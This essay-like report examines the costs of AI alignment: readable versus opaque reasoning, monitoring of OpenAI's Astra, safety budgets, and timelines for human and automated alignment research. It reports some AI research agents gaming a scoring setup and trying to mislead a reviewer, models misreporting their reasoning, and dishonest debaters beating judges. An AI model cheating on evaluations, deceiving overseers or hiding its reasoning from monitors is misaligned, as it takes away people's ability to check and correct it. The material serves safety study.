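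A developer could keep its agent and use a Scientist AI only to check the agent's actions, which preserves most of the capability but adds to the cost. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that the checker must be at least as smart as the agent, and that training it will take resources on the same scale as today's frontier models. At worst, the developer would pay for a second frontier system that only does checking. Bengio and colleagues plan to start more cheaply by adapting an existing frontier model into a checker, though they expect weaker assurances from it.

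Nobody knows yet how much worse a Scientist AI would be at the things it is designed to do. When Bengio and colleagues wrote their paper, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on specialised theories short enough for networks much smaller than a frontier model. LawZero has since published a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, the training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. That argument can't establish how well a real Scientist AI would perform against an ordinary model of the same size. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make the system safer and more accurate. If they are right, its shortfall on questions of prediction could shrink as it grows, but its shortfall on tasks that require action would remain.

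### Capability built and withheld

Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach what the company calls the Critical level in cybersecurity. Given the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful use. It also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, including ones that could serve either attack or defence.

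Refusals make the model less useful and reduce sales, though the developer can relax them later or keep using the full capability itself. In the meantime, some of the people the model turns away will have good reasons for asking. Pachocki describes the present as a narrow window for using the best models to secure critical systems, so refusing a legitimate defender reduces safety as well as revenue.

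The danger also remains, because the capability still exists inside the company. OpenAI isolates its work on Astra more strictly, encrypts saved copies of the model, monitors all of its activity and runs an alignment evaluation before internal use. It also monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says has a "significant compute cost". In August 2026, OpenAI reported that many Astra workloads remained paused until they met its new security standard. A developer that never built the capability would avoid this extra work, computing and delay, but it could not offer the capability to the defenders.

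### Plans that promise a low tax

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, argues that a safe design need not sacrifice much. He discusses two plans. Steven Byrnes's plan is for systems with a component that scores possible actions. The developer gets the system to think about human flourishing, identifies which parts of the network become active, and sets the scoring component to rate their activity highly. Herd's own plan is for agents built on language models. The developer states an agent's goals in ordinary language, and separate reviews check that the agent's plans serve those goals.

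Herd claims that both plans have low alignment taxes. He says the plans apply to the kinds of AI most likely to become generally capable, so nobody has to start a separate and slower project, and that they need little extra design work or computing power. If the tax is low enough, he expects most developers to accept it voluntarily, and survival might not require them to coordinate.

Herd's premise about which designs would lead has held up well for language models, since the leading companies are now building agents from them. His premise about computing power looks weaker. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra differs from the reviews Herd proposed, but it shows that checking an agent's behaviour at scale can be expensive. OpenAI still pays for it, so a leading company can evidently afford it.

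The larger problem is that a cheap plan shows that the tax is low only if the plan works. Pachocki reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack respected a boundary against manipulating people but violated the spirit of their learned values in other ways. Values that hold in one setting can evidently fail in another. Herd describes the result of his plans as a loose initial alignment and says nobody knows whether it would last in a system that keeps learning and changing itself. He still puts the chance of catastrophe at around 50%.

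Herd's plan for language models also depends on reviewers being able to see what an agent intends. He acknowledges that models may misreport their reasoning, and Astra suggests that this problem is getting worse. If developers have to examine the inside of a network instead of reviewing written plans, which takes less effort, his estimate of the tax will be too low.

### Why the cost may grow

How much a developer gives up by choosing a readable design depends on how good the unreadable alternatives are. In an ordinary transformer, each token passes through the network's layers in order, and the model continues its reasoning by reading back the text it has written. Astra partly uses a different method, in which a group of layers processes its own output several times before the model writes anything. People cannot read these intermediate steps. Kahn reports studies in which such "looped"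 transformers matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less computing power.

If those savings held in a frontier model, a readable model would need two to ten times the computing power to do the same work, an alignment tax of 100 to 900%. The readable model would perform as well as before, but competing models would need less computing power. OpenAI says it limited the technique in Astra to keep the reasoning readable, so Astra may save much less. Pachocki also expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to the design.

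Other research suggests why developers might abandon written reasoning. The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation system that replaced about 2,840 tokens of written reasoning with 10 tokens that nobody can read. Its recommendations remained about as good. *Latent Thought Flow* (2026) claims that a similar method beats written reasoning on both accuracy and efficiency.

Models that reason in a form people cannot read may not outperform readable ones on every task. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, report that such models score 97% on a test that rewards exploring many possibilities but only 34% on school mathematics problems, where small errors accumulate. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) finds that the gains do not carry over reliably from one task to another. The method in *Latent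 Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reduces computing costs and still produces thoughts in ordinary language, so developers may be able to get some of the savings without losing readability.

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were more worried about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not. They would have a second commercial reason to do so, because a model whose reasoning is partly hidden is harder for rivals to copy.

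A cautious developer has a reason to avoid opaque designs, even when they save computing power. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit the pace of AI progress. A developer that won't train a stronger model until it understands the current one could lose months trying to check an opaque design, so a readable one might be the better choice overall. A developer that skips the checking would save the computing power without the delay, which is why Kokotajlo wants an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

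## Money, computing power and people

Alignment research uses people and computers that a developer could otherwise use to build stronger models or serve customers. No leading developer seems to publish a budget for it, so outsiders count staff, grants or computing power, each of which leaves out a large part of the cost.

### What developers, charities and governments spend now

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety employs the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers, with another 500 in non-technical work such as policy. For 2022, the same author estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers.

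These numbers are rough because the author guessed what fraction of staff worked on safety at each organisation they could find. They admit that some guesses may be too high, while one commenter thinks the total is much too low. The count leaves out researchers who split their time between safety and other AI work, and the big developers probably have many of them. It also covers more than alignment, since technical safety includes work such as testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggests that everyone working on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, or a few hundred people.

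Public figures on computing power don't separate alignment from other research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) collects several of them. OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024, and about half in 2025. Anthropic's accounts show that serving paying customers took up at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73% or more went to research, building models, internal use and free users of Claude. Some of that was alignment research, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

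Charitable funding is easier to see. Longterm Wiki, an unreviewed reference site, puts philanthropic spending on AI safety at $110–130 million in 2024. Governments add a little more. The UK AI Security Institute, a public body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs a grant fund called the Alignment Project. The fund had reached £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first round went to about 60 projects in eight countries, so the average grant was around £450,000. Adding this fund to the developers' own budgets would count OpenAI's £5.6 million twice.

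Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a tally that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. At $1.35 to the pound, the Alignment Project's total funding is about 0.005% of that. Anthropic's spending is a smaller and more relevant base for comparison. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

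| Base | 1% | 10% | 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies' capital spending, 2026 ($725 billion) | $7.25 billion | $72.5 billion | $239 billion |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, first half of 2026 ($8.95 billion) | $90 million | $895 million | $2.95 billion |

The capital spending pays for data centres and equipment with many uses, so it is a poor stand-in for an AI research budget, but it gives a sense of scale. One percent of it is about 60 times what philanthropists gave in 2024. Divided among 600 technical researchers, 1% would be $12 million each and 33% would be about $400 million each. Very little of that could go on salaries for people who already do this work, so the rest would have to pay for computing power or for people who now do something else.

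### A fifth of compute, or a third of the budget

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to align superintelligence. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. Fortune (2024) describes the promise as a way to signal how serious the company was.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 and moved its work into wider research (Goldman, 2024). Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never got its 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for processors. According to a summary by Tech Brew, the New Yorker two years later put the team's share at 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

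OpenAI also never defined how to count the 20%, and safety's share of compute depends heavily on the definition. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of compute when it makes the promise, and uses 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth. If it promised 20 units in total, safety gets 1.3% of the compute used over the four years. If it promised 20 units every year, safety gets 5.3%. If it promised a fifth of each year's compute, safety gets 20%. OpenAI seems to have fallen short under all three definitions, because even 20 units spread evenly over four years would have given the team 5% of the first year's compute.

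Nobody appears to have published a calculation that leads to 20% rather than 10% or 40%. The best-known larger figure also appears to have no published calculation behind it. In a 2024 paper, which Gan cites, Bengio and a different group of co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Ethical use is a broad category, so alignment would get less than a third. The case for a large increase rests partly on how little work there is now; *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quotes an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. That is a good reason to think the share should rise, but it doesn't show by how much.

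The two proposals are closer than they look, because OpenAI's fifth is a share of all compute and the other proposal's third is a share of research compute. In Gan's model, a developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. A third of the research compute is therefore about 18% of the total, slightly less than OpenAI's fifth. If the extra compute for safety came from capability research, the developer would use about half as much compute for safety as for capability under either proposal, which is a safety tax of roughly 50% by Cotton-Barratt's definition.

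Gan comes closest to deriving the right share of compute for safety, though the result depends heavily on the model's inputs. The model covers the 18 months in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the top human experts. The developer's total compute doubles every six months, and safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Gan assumes that with 5% of compute on safety, the chance of losing control of AI during this period is 75%. A regulator then limits how much service customers may lose, and the developer moves as much compute from customers to safety as the limit allows.

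| Compute for safety | Services customers lose | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | none | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 11.5% | 58% |
| Over a third at first, falling to 5% by halfway | 11.5% | 51% |
| A varying share, with three times the budget | 34.5% | 36% |
| A varying share, with six times the budget | 69.1% | 30% |

Spending on safety early is better than spending evenly, and customers lose no more by it. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of the danger still to come. The developer also has less compute and weaker models at the start, so customers lose less when it moves a large share of its compute to safety. This result supports spending something like Bengio's third at the beginning, but not throughout.

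Gan says the probabilities are assumed inputs to a scenario. If the starting chance of catastrophe is 25%, the early-spending plan lowers it to 14%. The 5% starting share is also an assumption. OpenAI's record suggests the real figure could be lower, in which case the first extra spending might achieve more than the table implies.

A developer could also take the compute from capability research, which would delay its next models but not affect current customers. Gan finds that taking it from customers costs less if capability research uses less than about 64% of the developer's compute and the developer can, once the 18 months are over, sell the compute it no longer needs for research. Anthropic's figure is 73%, which suggests that taking the compute from capability research would cost less. But that figure includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

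The result also depends on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. Gan assumes that total value grows with the square root of the service provided. Short-run estimates of demand for AI suggest that it levels off much faster, which would mean that capability research should always contribute.

### How much society should be willing to pay

A developer's budget reflects what it can afford. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much society as a whole should spend. He starts with the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-1,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American policymakers use a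 value of around $10 million.

For a 1% risk of death, the calculation is

$10,000,000 × 0.01 = $100,000 per person

US output was about $86,000 per person in 2024, so removing a 1% risk is worth more than a year of the country's output. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, the payment can be spread over that period at $5,000 per person each year, or just over 5% of output. Jones says spending 5% a year "could be justified", depending on how effective it is.

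The condition matters because $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. A programme that removed half of it would be worth $50,000 a person, and one that had no effect would be worth nothing. The calculation also can't be scaled up indefinitely, because the $10 million is based on people's choices about small risks. For a 50% risk, it gives $5 million a person, which very few people have.

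Jones therefore builds a model in which spending reduces the risk by varying amounts and people also care about consumption. In most of the cases he tries, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even if future generations count for nothing. The investment blog post *Preventing the Terminator scenario* reports some of the individual results. In the main case, the best amount to spend is about four times what the US government spends on defence. It falls to 8.3% of GDP if the risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if the spending can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half. Counting the lives of children and grandchildren raises it to 29.5%.

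These results vary so much because nobody knows how large the risk is or how much spending would reduce it. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by more than a factor of ten. The effect of spending is even harder to estimate, because no one has measured how much a billion dollars of alignment research lowers the chance of catastrophe. If the reduction is close to zero, the right budget is also close to zero, even if the risk is large.

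Jones supports the general scale with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in lost activity to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At the same rate, a 1% risk would justify about 13% of one year's GDP, or 0.7% a year over 20 years. The pandemic is therefore a better precedent for the bottom of his range than for 5%, but even the bottom is far above current spending.

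*The Economics of p(doom)* gives a higher figure, based on how much an ideal planner would give up for safe AI. Its low estimate of the risk comes from Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction. Even with his estimate, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, for ever. The paper concludes that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal".

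That conclusion needs another step, because the paper's 10% is the most that society should pay to guarantee the good outcome, and alignment research comes with no such guarantee. The model also assumes that advanced AI will raise economic growth to 30% a year, which makes people in the safe future extremely rich and losing that future extremely bad.

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) describes a similar gap, of more than a thousandfold. It summarizes Jones's range as 1–8% of GDP, or about $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the United States, though $1.5 trillion is really about 5% of GDP and 8% would be $2.3 trillion. The thousandfold gap is arithmetically correct, since $290 billion is over 2,000 times what philanthropists gave in 2024. But it measures how much success would be worth, and is little guide to how much the field could usefully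 spend next year.

### Whether more money would help

One percent of US GDP, divided among the 600 people who work on technical safety, would give each of them nearly $500 million a year, more than they could spend well. A more useful question is what stops the field from using a few times its present budget.

The supply of experienced researchers is one limit. The number of technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, and at that rate a tenfold increase would take ten years. Beginners are plentiful. Research fellowships turn away most of their applicants, and far more people are due to complete one in 2026 than the technical field employed in 2025. Newcomers lack supervisors and jobs afterwards. Money can create the jobs, and high salaries could attract experienced people from capability research within months. But more money wouldn't speed up the ten years it takes to gain ten years'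 experience, and some research steps have to be done in sequence however many people are available.

For researchers outside the big companies, a modest amount of money can matter a lot. Tice and colleagues could not afford the repeat runs that would have shown whether the small capability losses they measured were real. Each run took 20,000 hours of processor time, which would cost $50,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. DIGIT reported that the Alignment Project offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits at its launch, enough for about 135 such runs. In the UK government announcement, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "under-resourced". He seems to be right about experiments like this one, though he was helping to launch a fund that was seeking donors.

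Outside researchers can use computing credits to rent processors and study open models with 7 or 70 billion parameters, but they need the developer's permission to retrain the most capable models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This limits how much outside funding can achieve on the systems that matter most, unless developers agree to give more people access or governments require them to.

Inside a frontier developer, the limit is how the company allocates its processors. OpenAI had the processors that its Superalignment team asked for but used them for other things, so raising more money would not have fixed the team's shortage. More money might not even add compute quickly, because developers have to book much of their capacity years in advance, as The Indian Express explains. Anthropic says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded what it has. A developer that wants to double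 its safety research next month therefore has to take processors from its customers or its next model, even if it has plenty of cash. For this reason, a properly defined promise of a share of compute is worth more than a promise of money.

Returns also fall as spending rises. In Gan's model, giving up 11.5% of customer services cuts the chance of catastrophe by 24 percentage points. Tripling that sacrifice cuts it by another 15 points, and then doubling it cuts it by only 6 more. These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions about how compute turns into knowledge, which nobody has tested. Still, the pattern is plausible, since a team with few processors will run its most informative experiments first. It also suggests that going from 1% to 10% would help much more than going from 20% to 30%.

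The hardest problem with any target is deciding what work counts towards it. InstructGPT was alignment work that also gave OpenAI a better product, and Leike's rough guess is that it cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. A company that counted all such work could claim to be near a 20% target without doing any research on superintelligence. Tech Brew quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", and a target encourages companies to define "safety-adjacent" broadly.

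An inspector could verify roughly how much compute goes to research, because cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, according to work Gan cites. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, because the same experiment can serve both. Gan tests how much this ignorance could raise the risk of catastrophe when a regulator has to fix the shares in advance. In the worst case, not knowing whether safety work also advances capability raises that risk by 5.9 percentage points, because customers lose less from safety work that also speeds up capability, and the regulator could have demanded more of it. Finding out whether safety research is unusually unproductive would not reduce that worst-case increase.

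A regulator could avoid some of the relabelling by counting only work with no obvious commercial use, such as training deceptive models to see whether auditors can catch them. But that rule would exclude useful research because it also improves the product, and give companies a reason to do less of it. It might be better to require developers to publish a list of the projects they count, with the compute and staff for each. Outside researchers could then dispute what is on the list, which they can't do with a single percentage.

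## How many years the research would take, and whether AI labour shortens them

Even a developer with plenty of money and processors may have to wait for alignment research to produce answers. Estimates of that wait range from months to centuries. None of them comes from data on how fast the research progresses, so each depends on its author's beliefs about the problem, especially about how much people can learn from AI systems weaker than the ones they fear.

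### Estimates and the beliefs behind them

*Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) treats alignment as demanding engineering, and its minimum of 50% more serial time or two more years, whichever is less, is one of the lower estimates. (AGI is AI with general ability at about the human level.) A careful project has more to build and test, and can't always use the fastest method. It needs extra components that let people see what the system is doing. People also have to approve the system's major steps, which limits it to their speed. When the system behaves strangely, the team stops to find out why instead of trying patches until it runs again.

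Yudkowsky also expects people to underestimate the delay, as they do in ordinary projects. In an experiment he recalls, students made nearly the same predictions for a project's best case and average case, and the actual outcome was usually slightly worse than their worst case.

His minimum is for a project that needs only a 25% chance of success. A 90% chance would presumably take longer, but he gives no figure for that.

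The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, is much more pessimistic. In If Anyone Builds It's *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, where ASI means superintelligence, MIRI argues that scientists usually reach the truth by first believing something false and then finding evidence against it. For example, scholars had agreed by the year 500 that the Sun goes around the Earth, and believed it until Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter. With alignment, the evidence that refutes a wrong theory could be a superintelligence that kills everyone. MIRI therefore thinks that a hundred years with unlimited retries would probably be enough, but that three hundred years without them would very likely end in agreement on a wrong answer.

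If MIRI is right, a long delay achieves little unless researchers can use it to run informative tests. The argument holds only if experiments on weaker AI systems are a poor substitute for retries. If each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the last, developers get many partial tests of their methods before a mistake becomes fatal.

Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, relies on such tests in *Putting up Bumpers*. He thinks existing training methods can probably align early systems that match human experts in some important fields, and that some known technique would expose such a system if it were dangerously misaligned. His plan, the cycle of audits and retraining from the first section, uses about half a dozen largely independent checks, such as examining a model's internal workings and trying to provoke it into misbehaving. Researchers would not have to wait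 for a full scientific understanding of alignment, which Bowman says could easily take many years.

The time Bowman's plan needs depends on how many rounds of training and auditing it takes. If each round took a month and the team needed six, the work would take half a year. But each round also favours models that happen to get past the checks. Bowman thinks a developer with excellent and varied checks could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without undermining them. With only two or three checks and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could produce a model that passes but is still misaligned. He also allows that the process could be enormously slow and expensive, for example if every problem forced the team to discard a large part of a training run.

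Bowman's plan covers a narrower range of systems than MIRI's argument. He expects the plan's assumptions to start failing once AI is substantially better than people at reasoning. He hopes that by then the early systems will be able to do much of the safety research.

Anthropic describes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard alignment will be. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient, so alignment adds little to the months developers already spend on training and testing, and two extra years of work would be mostly unnecessary. In the intermediate scenario, at which Anthropic mainly aims the bumpers plan, alignment is tractable but not trivial. The work could take months or years, depending on how often methods fail and need replacing, so two extra years might be enough. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can reliably align a system smarter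 than people. Two extra years could not make superintelligence safe, and the most useful thing research can produce is evidence that developers should stop.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a finer scale with five levels of difficulty, from trivial to impossible, with the Apollo programme in the middle. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* discusses his scale and guesses that the work is 10–20% done. If the total completed work doubles every three years, as the number of technical safety researchers recently did, the field would need roughly seven more years to finish if 20% is done now, or ten if 10% is. Doubling the growth rate would halve both figures, and the essay proposes to more than double it.

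This calculation assumes that a thousand researchers can do in one year what a hundred can do in ten, which is clearly false for some kinds of research.

### Work that has to happen in order

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argues that adding researchers cannot speed up some alignment work. He gives a made-up example in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Nine hundred of them divide into pieces that each take one person five years, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other hundred consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people are available.

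If AGI were 26 years away, the field would have just enough time to finish. If someone then brought AGI forward by two years, the field would fail, even if that person had also completed all 900 years of the divisible work. Soares uses this example against researchers who justify advancing AI capability by saying that they advance alignment more. They may be using up scarce serial time to do work that others could have done later.

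Soares thinks the part of the research that must be done in sequence consists largely of finding the right concepts. Researchers may have to rebuild a field's basic ideas before they can state its problems properly, as Einstein did with general relativity. Sometimes a new generation has to learn slightly wrong ideas before it can see what is wrong with them. Work on how existing systems behave is easier to divide, because many people can make observations at once.

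He invented his numbers, but he thinks 25 years would be fast for several rounds of conceptual change. The historical support for this is uncertain. Einstein published general relativity about ten years after special relativity, a long time for one theory but much less than a generation. Nobody knows how many such changes alignment needs, if any.

A smaller example shows why this matters for AI labour. Suppose alignment would take ten years at the present level of effort, and four of those years are serial. The time needed is

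total years = 4 + 6 ÷ (increase in labour)

| Labour on the six divisible years | Total time |
|---|---|
| Present level | 10 years |
| 2 times | 7 years |
| 5 times | 5.2 years |
| 20 times | 4.3 years |
| Unlimited | 4 years |

The first fivefold increase saves almost five years. Going from twentyfold to unlimited labour saves less than four months.

AI could overcome this limit if it worked faster as well as in greater numbers. Suppose three of the four serial years are spent thinking and one is spent waiting for experiments. If AI systems could think ten times as fast as people, the three years of thinking would shrink to 0.3. With twenty times as much labour, the divisible work would also take 0.3 years, so the total would be 0.3 + 1 + 0.3, or 1.6 years. Millions of AI workers would therefore help much less than AI that is good at the conceptual steps.

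### What AI researchers have managed so far

Anthropic has tested AI labour on divisible work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of model misbehaviour that already have public tests, including deception, seeking power, and sycophancy, here meaning giving in to a user's false belief. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one processor and submit it for scoring. The agents could read one another's results but could not copy answers from a stronger model.

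On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that rises from 60 to 70 on a test with a maximum of 100 has gained 10 of the 40 points it could have gained, a share of 0.25. Chen and colleagues then combined the shares from the three to five tests for each failure with a geometric mean. With two tests, shares of 0.4 and 0.1 give 0.2, the square root of their product, while the ordinary average would be 0.25. If a method doesn't improve the score on one of the tests, its combined score is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing a single test. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

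For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a further test that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When another AI tried to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation, the retrained models did better than the originals on almost every failure. But in two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system achieved only 23% and 29% of the possible improvement.

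To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each person had up to eight hours to develop one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

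Another result is better evidence on whether the agents need people. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and both sets did about equally well. An agent costs about $4 an hour, excluding the processor it trains on, while the human researchers were paid $150. At those prices, a twentyfold increase in this kind of labour is easily affordable.

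In another test, closer to real practice, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% for alignment on the ten failures, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. Sonnet 5 was directly improving the score used in this comparison, while the full training had broader aims, so the seven-point gap probably understates the difference between the two training efforts.

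Soares would expect all of this work to divide well. The agents mostly developed methods that were already in the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same basic technique. Their speed also depended on quick feedback. Five agents working in parallel can make 150 attempts in 30 rounds, which take 15 hours if each attempt needs half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will appear only when an AI works for days, and that studying them will require many long runs. If each attempt took two weeks, the same 30 rounds would take more than a year.

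The same Claude model did much worse when it had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents built on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other about detecting when new data differ from what a model was built for. For each paper, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and processors for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. They gave one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

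The agents handled nearly all the engineering without help, and their surveys of earlier research impressed the reviewers. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with. But they gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats to their conclusions instead of redesigning the studies. Both agents used less than half of their model budget.

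Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who knew that an AI had done the work, may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same problems, so these were probably not specific to one model or its software. They plan to try newer models, which may do better. Still, the agents failed at choosing which ideas deserved more time and recognising when a study had not answered its question. Serial research depends heavily on that kind of judgement, so in mid-2026 AI labour was shortening the six years in the example much more than the four.

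### Letting AI do most of the work

AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. In the slowdown, a fictional company called OpenBrain solves alignment in months by letting AI systems do all the coding and most of the intellectual work. Hundreds of top human researchers would have needed many years without the AIs. People still read the experiment reports and argue about the evidence, because they do not fully trust the AIs.

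OpenBrain starts with Safer-1, a misaligned model that reasons in plain English, so people can watch what it is doing. The company uses this model to find out which training produces the intended goals. It then uses what it learned to train Safer-2, which is aligned. The next model, Safer-3, is much smarter, and people can no longer understand its design, but Safer-2 can. From then on, each model helps to align its successor.

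The timetable works only if alignment involves very little serial work or the AIs do that work much faster than people. The plan also starts from a capable model with readable reasoning, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra suggests that such models may become harder to find. Kokotajlo and colleagues offered the scenario as a prediction, not a recommendation. Their later scenario, AI 2040, describes what they think should happen, and it allows what Rodriguez and Cox call a "cautious decade" for alignment.

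### Checking the results

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AIs doing alignment research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AIs were honest and trying to help. An expert can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid, but it is much harder to judge whether good behaviour in a test predicts how a more capable model will behave when it has real power. Developers can't safely find out by giving the model that power and seeing what happens.

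Combining many results is also difficult. Suppose a developer starts with a 50% chance that its next model is scheming, then reads ten studies that each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that none of the studies contains a mistake of its own, but all ten rely on the same assumption about how models form goals. If there is a 10% chance that this assumption is wrong and the studies provide no evidence, the chance of scheming is about 5%, roughly fifty times higher.

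Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find than the same errors made by people. Rewarding an AI for work that people approve of leaves in place the mistakes they fail to notice. Copies of the same model will tend to make the same mistakes. Some of those mistakes will be unlike human ones. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal a test's purpose to the model taking it. The volume of work will make careful reading harder, and people may be unable to understand some arguments about superintelligence.

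Slow checking would reduce the time AI labour saves. In the ten-year example, if people spend two of the six divisible years checking results, and no more qualified people can be found, twentyfold labour speeds up only the other four. The research then takes 4 + 2 + 0.2, or 6.2 years, instead of 4.3. A developer could save those two years by skipping the checking, but it would not know whether the research was right.

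AI systems might also help with the checking. One proposal is debate, in which one AI defends a claim, another attacks it and a person decides who is right. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, describes experiments at OpenAI in which people played both debaters and argued about physics problems. Dishonest debaters learned to win with long, complicated arguments in which neither side could find the flaw. Irving says this problem still has no good solution, and he thinks it could affect any method that relies on an AI to explain its answers to a weaker judge.

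Bowkis and colleagues deliberately leave out AIs that sabotage the research. Bowman warns that if the AIs doing the research are misaligned, a developer may either recognise the danger and lose much of the benefit of its best tools, or trust them and fail to notice what they have done.

A monitor found that agents in Anthropic's experiment cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its methods. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from these attempts. They add that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and the monitor may have missed some cheating. Fixed tests limited the damage in this experiment, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether an argument about superintelligence is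 honest.

### Evidence from below human level

Irving now runs research at Resolution, which he co-founded after leaving the UK AI Security Institute. In the interview, which Reed dates to June 2026, he says that the leading companies' alignment plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. All the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important respects, so people can usually tell good work from bad and correct the model. Once models pass that level, they will increasingly supply the feedback used to train themselves and their successors.

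Irving compares a model trained by people who can't fully judge its work to a Go program that trains against a single weak opponent. The program learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. The model might likewise learn to satisfy its trainers without doing what they want. Irving also recalls Sparrow, a DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it would readily write racist poems.

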